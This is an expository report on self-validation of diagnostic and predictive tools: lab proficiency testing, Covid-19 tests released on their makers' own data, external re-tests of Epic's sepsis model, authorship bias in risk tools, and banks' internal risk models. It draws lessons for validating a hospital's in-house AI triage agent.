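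A ready-made product can thus be worse than an in-house one if nobody has validated it for the job. Sometimes the manufacturer's instructions are wrong. In a 2013 round for CD45, a protein found on white blood cells, one ready-to-use product gave poor stains in every laboratory that followed the instructions. Laboratories that added a heating step, against the manufacturer's advice, got much better stains.

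A good in-house assay can also match an approved one. *“Interchangeability” of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays* (Torlakovic, Lim and colleagues, 2019) combined 376 comparisons from 22 studies. It took an approved assay as the standard and measured how often other assays put patients on the same side of a treatment threshold. When the threshold was 1% of tumour cells, in-house assays using the approved assay's antibody, 22C3, had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 100%. In-house assays using a different antibody had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 92%. An approved assay designed for another drug had a sensitivity of 60%.

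Torlakovic and colleagues conclude that a laboratory without an approved assay for its purpose should build and properly validate its own, rather than use one approved for something else. They also caution that although in-house assays can achieve these excellent figures, not every laboratory will achieve them. This helps reconcile their results with NordiQC's. The best in-house assays are about as good as approved ones, but more of the in-house assays are bad.

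### Difficult samples and outside feedback

The apparent size of the gap also depends on which samples the organiser chooses. *External quality assessment demonstrates that PD‐L1 22C3 and SP263 assays are systematically different* (Dodson, Parry and colleagues, 2019) reports three rounds of a British scheme. In the pilot round, 6 of 11 in-house 22C3 assays failed, compared with 1 of 7 approved ones. In the next two rounds, there was no significant difference between in-house and approved assays on samples with plenty of PD-L1 or none. In the first of those rounds, in-house 22C3 assays gave lower readings than approved ones on a sample near the treatment threshold, but that difference had disappeared by the second.

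The approved assays did not agree with each other near the threshold either, so a patient could qualify for a drug with one approved assay but not another.

Dodson and colleagues point out that a test set can easily hide such problems. Under laboratory guidelines, a new assay should reach 90% agreement with an established one. If 55% of the samples are clearly negative and 35% are strongly positive, almost any reasonable assay will reach 90%. A hospital could similarly make its triage agent look better than it is by testing it mainly on heart attacks and sprained ankles. Patients whose urgency is hard to judge matter most for validation.

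These staining comparisons are less blind than the genetic ones. The laboratories do not know the expected result, but the British assessors had to know which assay each laboratory had used, because they judged each slide against the standard for that assay. They might unintentionally have been a little harder on in-house slides.

Outside testing seems to help laboratories improve. Between 2003 and 2006, 352 laboratories failed a NordiQC test for one of six proteins, received specific advice and took the test again. Of the 227 that changed their method, 74% passed the second time, compared with 18% of the 125 that changed nothing. The laboratories that took the advice may have been more careful to begin with, but the difference is large, and NordiQC could give the advice only because it had seen what worked in other laboratories.

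Some of the SPOT/Dx methods could be adapted for AI agents. For the dry samples, each laboratory sent in its own data file, a contractor inserted the mutations, and the laboratory ran the altered file through its software. Some laboratories found the last step difficult because many programs did not readily recognise files from outside. An organiser could insert invented patients into a copy of a hospital's record system and see what the hospital's agent does. That would be more work than posting a slide, because the agent also needs test results and replies to its questions while it works.

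### What a good score leaves out

The laboratories in these comparisons may be better than average. CAP recruited SPOT/Dx volunteers from laboratories already enrolled in its proficiency tests, and some steering committee members expected more variation among other laboratories. NordiQC's figures support that suspicion. In its last test before the 2015 review for the oestrogen receptor, another breast cancer protein, 73% of returning laboratories passed, compared with 51% of newcomers.

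Laboratories also know when a sample is a test. Laudus and colleagues acknowledge that staff do not always handle these samples as they would a patient's, and the organiser can do little except ask them to. A laboratory might give the sample to its most experienced technician or run it twice. Hospital staff could similarly correct an AI agent's answers before submitting them.

The SPOT/Dx organisers also did not collect the reports that laboratories would have written for doctors, so they could only guess how many errors would have changed a treatment. A report that names the wrong KRAS mutation may do no harm, because any of the listed mutations rules out panitumumab. Missing the mutation entirely is much worse, because the doctor may then prescribe the drug.

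A prenatal screening test can be accurate in the laboratory and still be wrong for most of the women who test positive. These tests look for signs of genetic disorders in the fetus by examining DNA fragments in the pregnant woman's blood, some of which come from the placenta. Laboratories have offered them as in-house tests. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wanted the FDA to close what it called a loophole, cites 2022 New York Times reporting on the harm that inaccurate results can do.

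Suppose a disorder affects 1 pregnancy in 4,000 and a laboratory's test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%. These figures are invented and generous. If 400,000 women take the test, 100 of the pregnancies are affected and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags about 400 of the 399,900 unaffected pregnancies. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is therefore only about 20%.

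If a proficiency testing organiser sent the same laboratory five affected and five unaffected samples, the laboratory would have about a 95% chance of getting all ten right. The organiser has to include plenty of affected samples to find out whether the test can detect them, so the score can't show what happens when almost nobody has the disorder.

A follow-up test such as amniocentesis can correct a false alarm, but it carries a small risk of miscarriage, and the woman has to wait for the result. She can make a better decision if the laboratory tells her at the start that most positive results are wrong.

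An approved commercial test with the same accuracy would raise just as many false alarms. But a reviewer could refuse to let a laboratory advertise "99% accuracy" without also stating how often a positive result is right. CLIA does not require a laboratory to calculate this before offering the test.

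## Covid-19 tests released on their makers' own validation

Proficiency testing mostly covers tests that laboratories already use routinely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments let laboratories and companies put new tests into use based on their own validation, and outsiders examined many of them only afterwards. This was a natural experiment in self-validation, but an imperfect one, because the makers were rushed, had few samples and faced a new virus.

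The makers produced three kinds of test. Molecular tests look for the virus's genetic material and are generally the most accurate. Antigen tests look for its proteins and usually give a result within half an hour. Antibody tests look in the blood for signs of a past infection, so they can't diagnose a current one.

### The failed government test

Normally, an American hospital laboratory could have made its own coronavirus test and used it without asking the FDA. But under the emergency rules, from 4 February 2020 the FDA expected every Covid-19 test, including a laboratory's own, to have an emergency use authorisation (EUA). To get one, a maker only had to give the agency reason to believe that the test may be effective, but it still had to submit data and wait for an answer.

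The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received the first EUA that same day, one day after it completed its application. It sent its test to 115 laboratories. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported trouble with one component, and two days later 26 had, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). CDC had manufactured the kits in its own facilities. An FDA official who visited CDC concluded that the test's design was sound but that the kits had been contaminated during manufacture.

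The FDA's review probably couldn't have prevented this failure, because the reviewers looked at data on the test's design and the fault arose in production. The laboratories that received the kits found the fault within days, when they tried to validate them. CDC itself was able to carry on testing, so if it had been the only user, as the builder of an in-house tool is, the fault might have stayed hidden for longer.

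No other test had an EUA until 29 February, when New York State's health department received one. The FDA believed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing, but on 21 February CDC told it that the number was seven. For nearly three weeks after the first complaints, the country depended on a single test that few of these laboratories could use.

It is less clear how much of the delay the approval requirement caused. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply for an EUA, and virus samples were scarce. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had looked for validation material said that getting it was at least somewhat challenging. The FDA received no clinical validation data from anyone except CDC until the end of February, according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But one developer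 told the inspector general that the obstacles before 29 February were too high for it to apply, so it did no testing.

### The first 125 applications from laboratories

On 29 February 2020 the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could start testing patients once they had validated their own tests and notified the agency. They then had 15 working days to apply for emergency use authorisation. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*, which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton wrote for the agency in 2021, lists two further safeguards. A laboratory had to state in its reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test, and it had to check its first five positive and first five negative results against an authorised test.

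Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week, 65 had done so by late March and 245 by 11 May. The agency had authorised only 23 tests by the end of March. Letting laboratories start before review clearly got many of them testing sooner, but it did not account for all of the growth in notifications, because on the same day the FDA also published an application template for laboratories and asked for fewer patient samples.

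The check on the first ten results was sensible but revealed little about a test's sensitivity. Suppose a test misses one infected person in five, and 10% of the people who take it are infected. Only about 2% of its negative results are wrong, so a laboratory that rechecks five negatives has about a 10% chance of finding an error. A hospital would learn just as little by double-checking the first five patients its triage agent called non-urgent.

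The FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories. Two of its officials reported that 82 (66%) had design or validation problems (Shuren and Stenzel, 2020, *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*). The Pew Charitable Trusts, which supported a stronger role for the FDA, called these applications a sample. GAO explains that they were the first 125 to arrive, so they may not be typical of later ones.

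Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the FDA had put laboratories on the "honor system". In most problem cases, the agency worked with the laboratory to correct the fault and let testing continue. It refused "several" applications, but the article gives no exact number for either group. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that, of the seven laboratories that came forward in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had design or validation problems.

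The rush explains some of this, but probably not all. In its 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests, the FDA cited data from New York State, which also reviews such tests outside emergencies. More than half of the original applications to the state had faults that prevented approval, including design flaws and inadequate validation data.

Shuren and Stenzel saw similar problems in commercial tests, so the figure of 82 does not show that laboratories did worse than companies. They had some reason to stress the problems, because they used the episode to argue for a law covering all clinical tests. Their article does not list the problems.

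### A faulty application and a wrong result

Some faults in an application are weak evidence that a test is inaccurate. FDA officials told GAO that only a full review would reveal some problems, such as validation with "contrived" samples instead of live viral ones. Laboratories make contrived samples by adding virus material to ordinary human specimens. These are less reliable than patient samples, but the FDA itself had recommended them in February and went on to authorise 59 requests that relied on them. In May, when patient samples were easier to get, it began to recommend patient samples instead. A laboratory that had followed the earlier advice could find its data out of date by the time a reviewer opened the file, even if its test worked well.

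Contamination is a much more serious fault, because it can make a healthy person test positive.

Other faults in a validation leave it unclear whether the test works. Suppose a laboratory tries its test on ten infected samples and detects all ten. A test that misses a quarter of infections would still do that about 6% of the time. When a reviewer asks for more samples, the test may still be good, but the laboratory has not yet shown that it is.

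The 66% is therefore not an error rate, and an error rate can't be calculated from it. But the problems were more than paperwork. Tests stayed in use for weeks or months before the FDA looked at them, and the EUA's requirement to report suspected false results did not apply to a test's maker until the test had an EUA. The inspector general concluded that some patients may have received wrong results but that the effect on public health was unknown.

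Later figures are also inconclusive. By April 2021 the FDA had closed 1,294 requests about molecular tests, about half from laboratories and half from companies. It had refused only 83 (6%) for serious deficiencies, but it had also set aside 315 as low priority without a full review. Applicants had withdrawn another 145, some after the FDA pointed out deficiencies.

An EUA also did not guarantee correct results. In January 2021 the FDA warned that Curative's authorised test could give false negatives if clinics ignored its instructions. The test was authorised for people with recent symptoms, but Pew reports that clinics were giving it nearly a million times a week, often to people with no symptoms. An AI tool could easily be used outside its authorised purpose too.

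### Antibody tests sold without review

The FDA was even more lenient with antibody tests. From 16 March 2020, a company or laboratory could offer one without ever applying for an EUA. It had to validate the test, notify the FDA and state in its reports that the agency had not reviewed it. The FDA reasoned that researchers needed these tests to learn how far the virus had spread, and that they were not meant for diagnosing patients.

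By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed poorly. Others came with false claims that they could diagnose Covid-19 or had FDA approval. On 4 May the FDA told commercial makers to apply for an EUA within ten working days. Its officials later called the original policy "flawed".

The FDA had also arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, to evaluate the tests in its own laboratories. An FDA official believed that this was the first time the government had formally tested diagnostic products and used the results to decide what could be sold. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The institute evaluated both tests already on sale and tests the FDA wanted more information about, so this is not a failure rate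 for the whole market.

By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from the list of those it allowed on the market. The total combines tests with significant problems and tests whose makers never applied, so it doesn't show how many were faulty. Some of those makers may have had good tests and decided that applying was not worth the trouble, but many may have known that a reviewer would find problems.

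### Germany's check of 122 rapid tests

Under Europe's older rules, makers could certify their own rapid antigen tests for professional use, as they could most AI pathology products. Germany's health ministry did not want to pay for bad tests, so it asked the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a government agency, to compare them.

*Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The institute and its partners mixed swabs from infected people into 50 samples and tried all 122 products on nearly identical sets. Two technicians read each result independently, and doubtful results counted in the product's favour.

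The pass mark was low, since a product had to detect only 75% of the 17 or 18 samples with the most virus (roughly a million or more copies of its genetic material per millilitre). Even so, 26 of the 122 products (21%) failed. *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) clarifies that two of the 26 showed a faint positive line for every sample, including virus-free controls. Of the other 24, 15 detected fewer than half of the samples with the most virus, and two of those 15 detected none.

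The makers of nearly all the products claimed a sensitivity above 90% in their instructions. On the full set of 50 samples, the best product detected 86%, and the 96 that passed detected 54% on average. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest that makers had tested their products on only a few samples or had picked samples with a lot of virus.

The institute chose the 122 tests from an official list of tests eligible for payment. A test could join the list only if its maker or distributor gave the German authorities documentation that it detected more than 80% of infected patients in the first week of symptoms. The 26 tests that failed had all been listed on the basis of such documentation.

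The samples partly explain the gap between claimed and measured sensitivity. The institute deliberately included samples with little virus, which any antigen test is likely to miss, and its mix of virus levels may differ from the mix among real patients. It also tested only one batch of each product. A separate study of patients, *Clinical Performance of Three Commercial SARS‐CoV‐2 Rapid Antigen Tests for Community-Dwelling Individuals*, allows a rough comparison for three makers.

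| Maker | Germany: samples with the most virus | Germany: all 50 samples | Infected people in the patient study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapigen (failed) | 17% | 6% | 46% |
| CerTest (failed) | 29% | 10% | 64% |
| SD Biosensor (passed) | 89–100% | 46–66% | 79% |

All three did better with patients than on the full German set, so the German percentages would be misleading estimates of everyday sensitivity. But the order is the same, and the two makers whose tests failed in Germany also did worst with patients, where neither came near 90%.

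### Why sellers and hospitals make different mistakes

The German tests, like the antibody tests that the FDA removed, were products for sale, and a seller's incentives differ from a hospital's. A company can sell more tests by printing a higher sensitivity on the box, and it may never hear from a patient who got a wrong result. A hospital laboratory has no packaged test to sell, and it gives results to doctors in the same building, who may notice when those results don't fit the patient. Germany's 21% is therefore not a reliable forecast of the share of in-house tools that are bad.

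The American laboratories seem to have had a different weakness, inexperience. The FDA found during the pandemic that many laboratories did not know what proper validation involves. The inspector general's survey, which covered companies as well as laboratories, also suggests that experience mattered. Of the 22 developers who had previously been through both an emergency authorisation and a regular FDA review, 20 received an EUA for their first Covid-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 (40%) with no such experience. Experienced developers may also have had more money and staff, and the survey includes only those who chose to answer. Still, most hospitals that build an AI agent are doing so for the first time, and an honest team can validate it poorly without realising.

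Commercial makers sometimes wanted outside review. In March 2020 the FDA also let companies sell diagnostic tests before it had reviewed them, but few took up the offer. One company that did said insurers would not pay for its test without an emergency use authorization (EUA), which also gave makers some protection from lawsuits. Germany similarly used payment to make companies accept an independent check. Payment would be harder to use this way with an in-house triage agent, because a hospital is unlikely to bill separately for it.

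### Ending an emergency exemption

The best argument for the February 2020 policy is that an imperfect test was often the only one available. A test that misses one infection in five still finds the other four, although it may falsely reassure the person it misses. This argument is weaker for most in-house AI. If a hospital delays its triage agent to validate it for another month, nurses can still triage patients.

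The argument also weakened during the pandemic. By the autumn of 2020 the FDA had authorised nearly 300 tests, and its officials believed that the risks of leaving others unreviewed were beginning to outweigh the benefits. But HHS had announced in August that laboratories no longer had to submit even their Covid-19 tests for review. The FDA then declined to review more than 200 of their applications to concentrate on other tests.

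At the end of September 2021, 285 laboratory tests and 85 commercial ones were still available without review, according to GAO. The FDA did not know whether anyone was using them. Nobody had decided at the start what would end the exemption, and the FDA stopped accepting new notifications only on 15 November 2021, more than 20 months after the policy began. HHS withdrew its announcement of the previous year on the same day.

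GAO recommended that the FDA decide this in advance, and in September 2025 the FDA published guidance on future emergencies. Akin Gump's *FDA's Latest On Emergency Diagnostics And A No-Frills Rescission* (2025) explains that the FDA would consider how urgently people need tests, whether authorised tests can meet the demand and how experienced the makers are. It would repeat the assessment periodically. A laboratory might now cite the March 2025 court ruling to argue that its own test is not a device and so needs no exemption.

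Officials have proposed several ways to release tests quickly without taking each maker's word that they work. Shuren and Stenzel proposed that the government authorise a small number of well-designed tests and have several manufacturers produce them in large quantities. This would avoid hundreds of separate validations, but a fault in one of the few designs would affect many more people. The HHS Office of Inspector General asked the FDA to study whether the government could validate all emergency tests itself. It also suggested certifying capable laboratories before the next emergency, so that they could start using their own validated tests at once. The government could base this certification on what it knows about laboratories from CLIA inspections, but it has no similar knowledge of hospital software teams.

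## Prediction models re-tested by people who did not build them

Prediction models resemble AI agents more closely than Covid-19 tests do, since they too are software that works from patients' records. Most of their builders were also in less of a hurry than the makers of the tests. The best-known outside test of such a model concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning system.

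### Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Although it was a vendor's product rather than an in-house system, the FDA had not reviewed it. Hospitals commonly used sepsis tools without FDA review, according to MedTech Dive. The agency did not clear an AI system for continuous sepsis monitoring until May 2026, when it cleared one from Bayesian Health (MedCity News, 2026).

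Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random true case above a random non-case) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital was an Epic customer, went back through 38,455 of the hospital's own patient stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and compared the model's scores with who had developed sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported an AUROC of 0.63.

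The paper's figures for an alert threshold of 6 give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Of the alerts, 12% were right, so staff who checked each patient only once would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they rechecked a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

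Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors had already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 was useful.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's figure was so much better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can look good by this standard if it detects sepsis at about the time the doctor does. One of the study's leaders said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic could therefore get a flattering figure without miscalculating or hiding anything.

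Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. The lower mortality could have other causes, but a model with a poor AUROC might still do some good if it makes staff more alert.

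A later study of 77,000 adults supported the criticism about timing. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments, by which time clinicians already suspected sepsis. The builders of the triage agent could make the same mistake if they tested it on old records that already contained the nurse's decisions.

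Results also differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

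In the Epic case, a customer exposed problems with a vendor's model, although the case is sometimes cited as a warning about in-house AI. Michigan had no reason to protect the model's reputation, and its result mattered to hundreds of other hospitals. An in-house model has no outside customer to test it this way. Even with such a customer, the correction was slow. The study appeared about three years after the model's release, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

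### The second version did better

Epic released a new version in 2022, a different kind of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

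| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the re-test confirmed the builder's figures. The new version also scored higher at every site than the old one, whose scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis.

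The last row of the table matters, however, because Wong and colleagues excluded some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. With those patients included, the model would have caught only 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed a model to identify them, but a hospital that heard "60% sensitivity" might expect the model to catch more cases than it would.

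The thresholds matter just as much in practice. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases than Emory does. Hospitals need local testing to choose a threshold even when the model is good.

The study may also have overstated the model's performance because the alerts were live. An alert could lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then helped to classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small.

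The second version is partly an in-house system, since the hospitals train or adjust it themselves. Mass General Brigham in Boston trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters, then ran it silently on almost 200,000 new ones before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used, so a builder who wanted an impressive figure could have published only the highest.

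They also published less favorable results. Under the definition used for training, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Including the 68% of patients who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis, raises the overall figure. At the setting that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, staff would have had to evaluate almost nine patients to find one case. This was good self-validation because the hospital tested the model before showing it to clinicians, tried several definitions and reported where it did badly.

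A prediction model's good results elsewhere are a poor guide to how well it will perform in a new hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 34 studies, most of them retrospective, and found an average AUROC of 0.913. But it estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Several studies had reused the same public datasets, so the review had less independent evidence than 34 separate studies would provide. Some of the review's authors work for AITRICS, a company in the field, which makes their caution more persuasive.

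### Do builders get better results than other people?

Measuring how much builders generally overrate their own work requires comparing many studies by builders with many studies of the same tools by others, rather than relying on one disputed model.

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examines nine tools that psychiatrists and prison staff use to judge whether someone is likely to offend. Most are checklists that a person fills in. The paper covers 104 samples with 30,165 people in all and checks whether each study had a designer of the tool among its authors.

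They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance scores 1.

| Who did the study | Samples in the collection | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A designer of the tool was an author | 12 | 6.22 |
| No designer was an author | 92 | 3.08 |

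The designers' ratio was twice as high, but the difference in accuracy is modest. If a tool is equally good at flagging offenders and clearing everyone else, a ratio of 6.22 means that it gets about 71% of each group right, and a ratio of 3.08 means about 64%.

The finding is also less certain than it first appears. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted them as cleared instead, they found no clear effect. The effect also became statistically borderline when they adjusted for offence type and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed. Only ten studies were by designers, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

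An earlier review found that designers got better results with three of these tools than other people did. The designers of two of the three then re-analysed the evidence and found no such difference. They may have been right, but they were not well placed to settle the question because they were assessing their own tools.

Singh and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap, and not all of them involve bias. Designers may train their assessors better and follow the manual more closely, test the tool on the kind of people it was made for, or leave disappointing results unpublished. The researchers found no sign that training or agreement between assessors explained the gap, but many studies reported neither.

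A prediction model calculates the same score whoever runs it, so careful use is a much less likely explanation for software than for a checklist. But builders of AI still choose the patients, the definition of a correct answer and the results they publish. In Epic's case, the definition alone made a large difference.

Twenty-five of the studies had an author who had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such statements. A reader can at least see when a hospital evaluates its own tool, because the hospital's name is on the paper.

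### The ordinary drop in a new place

A model usually does worse in a new hospital, even if its builder was scrupulous. Patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Some of the drop comes from overfitting, when a model fits chance patterns in its training data that don't recur. A drop in an outside test therefore doesn't by itself show that the builder was biased.

*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, by Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, reviews 2,030 outside tests of models for heart disease. The typical model lost 11% of its ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, measured by how far its AUROC exceeded 0.5. With that loss, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 in development would fall to about 0.77.

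They also classified the tests by how closely the new patients resembled those in the original study:

| New patients compared with the original ones | Typical loss | A model that started at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 4% | 0.79 |
| Related | 9% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | 17% | 0.75 |

This is encouraging for a hospital that trains a model on its own records and uses it only on its own patients, because most of the usual drop in performance seems to come from moving a model elsewhere. However, builders may have run a larger share of the tests on closely related patients, in which case bias could be making the drop in those tests look too small.

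*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* found outside tests for only 32 of 127 new models. The AUROC typically fell by 0.04 when the testers included some of the model's original authors and by 0.05 when they were entirely different people. If builders' bias were the main problem, those two figures should be much further apart. But builders decide which of their models to test again and which results to publish, and the comparison leaves out the 95 models that had no outside test.

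Newer AI models are not obviously more likely to be tested independently. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* covers 486 models and reports no independent external validation of any of them. The only tests on outside data were done by the investigators who developed the model and reported in the same article.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, argues that an in-house model might not need external validation immediately if its builders had a large dataset that represented the target population and did the internal validation properly. It also warns that making external validation compulsory can encourage researchers to run a meaningless test on whatever small dataset is convenient. This seems right, but the conditions are demanding. Although Mass General Brigham could train on a quarter of a million encounters,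 a small hospital that wants to predict a rare complication may have only a few dozen cases.

The advantage of using a model in the hospital where it was built also fades as the hospital's patients and record-keeping change. Building in-house avoids only the problems caused by moving a model to a new hospital. If the hospital has defined the outcome badly, as Epic did with sepsis, testing the model on the hospital's own patients with the same definition will repeat the mistake.

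The triage agent gets much less of this advantage. Its language model was developed elsewhere, on text that has little to do with this hospital's patients, so the hospital is a new setting for it. An agent built on a vendor's model therefore needs a local test, which a hospital can sometimes postpone for a prediction model it trained itself.

### Models that hospitals built for themselves

The most favourable evidence for in-house AI comes from health systems that measured whether patients did better. A study of deaths can show whether staff made good use of a model's ranking of patients, which an AUROC can't.

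Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals and health insurance, built a model that warns when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. The alerts go first to nurses working remotely, who review the record and contact the hospital if they are worried. Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals in Northern California at different times. This allowed Escobar and colleagues (2020) to compare patients whose scores reached the alert level after the launch with patients whose scores reached it in hospitals where nobody yet received the alerts.

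The first group had 15,487 hospital stays and the second had 28,462. After adjustment for differences between the patients, those with alerts were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. The staggered launch makes a general improvement in care over the same years a less convincing explanation than in a simple before-and-after study. But Kaiser did not choose the order of the hospitals at random, and hospitals may have improved in other ways around the time of their launch.

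The University of California San Diego built a sepsis model called COMPOSER and introduced it in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 sepsis patients treated before and after that date. They estimated that the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 3.5 points. More patients also received the recommended treatment on time, as one would expect if the alerts were working.

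San Diego's evidence is weaker than Kaiser's. San Diego had no group of hospitals still waiting for the system to compare against, the period after launch lasted only about five months, and the period before it included some bad months of the pandemic. Wong and colleagues note that the accuracy reported for COMPOSER is generally better than what they found for Epic's second version, but the two were not compared on the same patients in the same test.

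In both cases the evaluators belonged to the organisation that built the model, and some of them had helped develop it. That is a reason for caution, though death within 30 days is much harder to define favourably than sepsis or a correct alert. The builders could still choose which comparison to make, and health systems whose models made no difference have less reason to publish.

These results also depend on the whole arrangement, not just the model. A hospital that copied Kaiser's model but had no remote nurses to screen the alerts might get only more alarms. Kaiser could also compare many of its own hospitals, which is an unusual advantage. A single hospital with a new triage agent can make a smaller comparison, for instance by switching the agent on in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how long the sickest patients wait with it on and off.

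Unlike most hospitals, Kaiser and San Diego have their own research departments. Their studies show that an in-house model can save lives, but not how often such models do.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Hospitals usually want their models to be accurate, but large banks use some of theirs in a situation where an inaccurate answer saves them money.

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital because it is expensive. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank choose how to calculate how much capital it needed. The standard approach used fixed weights for most company loans. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant it needed less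 capital.

Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The bank also had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' default estimates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of large loans up to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen the model-based approach. Their models significantly underestimated defaults on the loans where the estimates set the capital requirement. Had the banks used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

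Behn and colleagues could test whether the financial crisis explained the bias, because supervisors approved the models in stages. For several years, the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others not yet under it. The bank estimated a default probability for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new approach affected its capital. The estimates that didn't affect capital showed no similar bias.

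They then looked at companies that had borrowed from more than one of these banks. A company's probability of defaulting in the next year doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks' estimates should be about the same. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. At the median estimate, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

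Two further findings make an innocent explanation less likely. The gap was larger where a bank had more to gain, for example when it was short of capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests somebody in the banks understood the risk.

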